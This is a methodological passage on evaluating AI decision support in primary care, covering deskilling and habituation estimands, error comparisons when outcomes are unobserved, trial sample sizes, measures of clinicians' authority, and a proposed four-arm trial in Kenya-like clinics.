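A pathologist may use an AI differently in her first week with it than in her third year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose four estimands, which are the exact quantities that a study sets out to estimate.

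Let Y be the average result at time t. It has four versions: Y(always) if clinicians have had AI from the start, Y(never) if they have never had it, Y(new) if they first get it at t, and Y(removed) if they had it until t. The last column uses the clinician from the section on skill and assumes that without AI she would have stayed at 80%.

| Estimand | Meaning | Definition | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
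| Global effect, τ | Constant use compared with none | Y(always) − Y(never) | 89.2 − 80.0 = +9.2 |
| Immediate effect, δ | First use compared with none | Y(new) − Y(never) | 88.5 − 80.0 = +8.5 |
| Habituation effect, Δ | Constant use compared with first use | Y(always) − Y(new) | 89.2 − 88.5 = +0.7 |
| Skilling effect, λ | Losing the AI compared with never having had it | Y(removed) − Y(never) | 70.0 − 80.0 = −10.0 |

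The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). Most trials aim to measure the global effect, so in this example they would show a gain of 9.2 points but not the loss of 10 points in unaided skill.

The signs of δ and Δ also suggest what to fix. If AI helps at first but the benefit shrinks (positive δ, negative Δ), clinicians may be growing too trusting or starting to ignore alerts, and interviews could show which. If it does harm at first but the harm fades, clinicians probably need practice before they use it with patients. The growing benefit in Penda's 2025 study can't be attributed to habituation alone, because the software and the coaching also changed.

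Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some clinicians to have AI throughout and others never to have it. The rest start using it or lose it at randomly chosen times. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. A trial that switches AI on and off from patient to patient can't estimate this effect, because a clinician's habits from the assisted cases may carry over to the others.

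The design leaves fewer clinicians for estimating the global effect, so it suits large trials. It also assumes that one clinician's decisions don't depend on whether her colleagues have AI, which is doubtful where officers work in neighbouring rooms and talk about their patients.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Written cases come with correct answers, but in real care a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Suppose an officer must decide whether to send a breathless patient to hospital. If he sends her home and she gets worse, everyone can see the mistake, but if he sends her to hospital, nobody learns whether she would have been fine at home.

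Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues developed a method for comparing decisions made by humans alone, humans with AI, and AI alone. They applied it to an experiment in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's advice. Wang and Baiocchi explain that the method sorts decisions into true and false positives and negatives according to what would have happened under a baseline decision.

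In the hospital example, the baseline is sending everyone home. Let D be 1 if the officer sends a patient to hospital and 0 if he sends her home. Let B be 1 if she would get worse at home and 0 if she wouldn't. Then

missed patients = P(D = 0 and B = 1)

unnecessary admissions = P(D = 1 and B = 0) = P(B = 0) − P(D = 0 and B = 0).

Researchers can count the missed patients directly, but not the unnecessary admissions, because P(B = 0) is unknown. Random assignment makes this probability the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison. The figures below are invented.

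| Per 1,000 patients | Officers alone | Officers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to hospital | 300 | 320 |
| Sent home and got worse | 35 | 25 |
| Sent home and stayed well | 665 | 655 |

With AI, officers miss 10 fewer patients and admit 10 more unnecessarily. The total number of errors is the same, but the AI has helped if missing a patient is worse than an unnecessary admission.

The AI alone is harder to assess because nobody acts on its advice. Suppose it would have sent 750 patients home. Officers working alone also sent 650 of these patients home, and 20 got worse. They sent the other 100 to hospital, and any number of those might have got worse at home. The AI alone would therefore have missed between 20 and 120 patients, compared with the officers' 35, so the trial can't show which is better. Researchers could narrow the range by asking independent experts about those 100 patients,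 or they could also compare the officers and the AI on written cases.

### How many patients a trial needs

Serious harm is rare in primary care, so a trial needs a great many patients to detect a change in it. If p₁ is the share of patients with a bad outcome without AI and p₂ the share with it, a standard approximation is

patients per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect / (1 − share lost).

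The table uses the Kenyan trial's assumptions, a design effect of 1.5 and a loss of 10% of patients. The design effect accounts for patients of the same officer tending to have similar results. The value 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
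| Treatment failure, a quarter lower | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure, a tenth lower | 2.0% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, a quarter lower | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, slightly more than the first figure. Two outside academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, estimated that a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients, which agrees with the last row. Agweyu's team decided not to extend the trial.

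Following more patients of the same officers helps less than it seems to. With m patients per officer,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike one officer's patients are. The trial planned for about 90 patients per officer, so a design effect of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.0056. With 180 patients per officer, the design effect would rise to 2. The trial would then have 18,000 patients instead of 9,000 but only about 1.5 times as much information. A large trial therefore needs many officers as well as many patients.

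Few services can run a trial of that size. Most will have to pool results with other services or measure something that happens more often and is closely tied to health, such as whether children with pneumonia get the right antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which main outcome suits a tool that helps with every kind of illness.

### Measuring authority

Authority over a decision includes the practical means to use it, which researchers can measure. Measuring them requires far fewer patients because each clinician makes many decisions.

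| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of planted wrong advice | Share of wrong suggestions rejected, minus share of right ones rejected | Clinicians may be more careful when they expect a test |
| Freedom from penalty | How often a justified override leads to a lower ranking, a reprimand or a demand to explain | Clinicians may avoid overrides because they fear a penalty that nobody has yet imposed |
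| Time for review | Share of cases in which the clinician had enough time for a proper check | Having the time doesn't mean she used it |
| Unaided skill | Accuracy without AI over the years, compared with clinicians who never had it | Test cases may be easier than real patients |

The subtraction in the first row matters because a clinician who rejects every suggestion would catch all the wrong ones. She would score 100 − 100 = 0, as would a clinician who accepts everything. The pathologists rejected 22.5% of the AI's wrong predictions and 6.7% of its right ones, a difference of only 15.8 percentage points. But most of the wrong predictions were on cases the pathologists couldn't solve alone either. Planted errors make a fairer test because researchers can choose mistakes that clinicians can detect from the record, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to.

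To test whether clinicians are penalized for overriding the AI, researchers should compare overrides with acceptances that independent reviewers found equally justified. If clinicians have to explain only the overrides, rejecting a suggestion is more burdensome than accepting it. Researchers should also count the clicks and seconds each takes.

None of these measures covers the patient's authority. A researcher could ask patients after the visit whether anyone had asked what mattered to them, and check whether what they said affected the plan. General satisfaction ratings are too crude for this. Patients in the Kenyan trial, for example, rated their visits without ever seeing the software.

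### A trial that could fail

A trial could test all three designs by randomly assigning 400 clinical officers to four groups of 100 for a year. The first group would work without AI, the second would get optional suggestions, the third would get optional suggestions with rationales, and the fourth would get both, plus a physician who reviews high-risk plans before treatment.

Each month, every officer would answer 20 written cases during paid working hours. The officers with AI would see its real output in 15 of them and a deliberately wrong suggestion in the other five. Researchers could use the 15 cases to compare officers alone, officers with AI and AI alone. Over the year, each group with AI would respond to 6,000 wrong suggestions. If a tenth of the variation in these responses comes from differences between officers, the responses would be enough to detect a rise in the rejection rate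 from 30% to 37%.

Researchers would plant errors in some of the plans in the reviewing physicians' ordinary queue. The physicians would know that this could happen but not when, and the software would stop those plans before they reached a patient. The researchers would also record how long each review took, how much time the physician had for it, and what happened to officers who overrode the AI.

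Research assistants would phone 200 of each officer's patients two weeks after their visits. If the failure rate and ρ matched the Kenyan trial's, the estimated difference between the combined AI groups and the group without AI would have a margin of error of about 0.33 percentage points. The proposed trial could probably rule out a rise in treatment failures from 2% to 2.5%, but it could easily miss a small benefit.

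The simplest version of the stepped double wedge would add an extra month at the end, when half of the officers with AI would lose it and half of those without it would get it. If the officers who lost the AI then scored at least 5 points below those who had never had it, that would count against the whole arrangement, no matter how well they had done with it.

The trial would have to use one version of the AI throughout, and newer models would probably outperform it before the results came out, so the accuracy figures would soon be out of date. How officers respond to wrong advice may change more slowly, since it also depends on their workload and their managers.

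Officers, patients and the district should agree before the trial on what counts as failure. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Device | Comparison | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optional suggestions | Suggestions alone with no AI | Officers give no more right answers than colleagues without AI, or reject wrong suggestions less than 20 points more often than right ones |
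| Rationales | Suggestions with rationales and without them | Officers reject wrong suggestions no more often when they see a rationale |
| Hybrid oversight | Officers with a reviewing physician and without one | Physicians stop fewer than half of the planted errors, spoil as many plans as they correct, or take up all the staff time that the AI saved |

Rationales that merely persuade could raise overall accuracy and still fail this test. Even if optional suggestions passed it, the AI alone might still outscore every group of officers. The district would then have no evidence that the officers' overrides improve diagnosis, and it would have to justify keeping the decision with them by pointing to what the written cases leave out, such as examining Ruth and asking about her stall.
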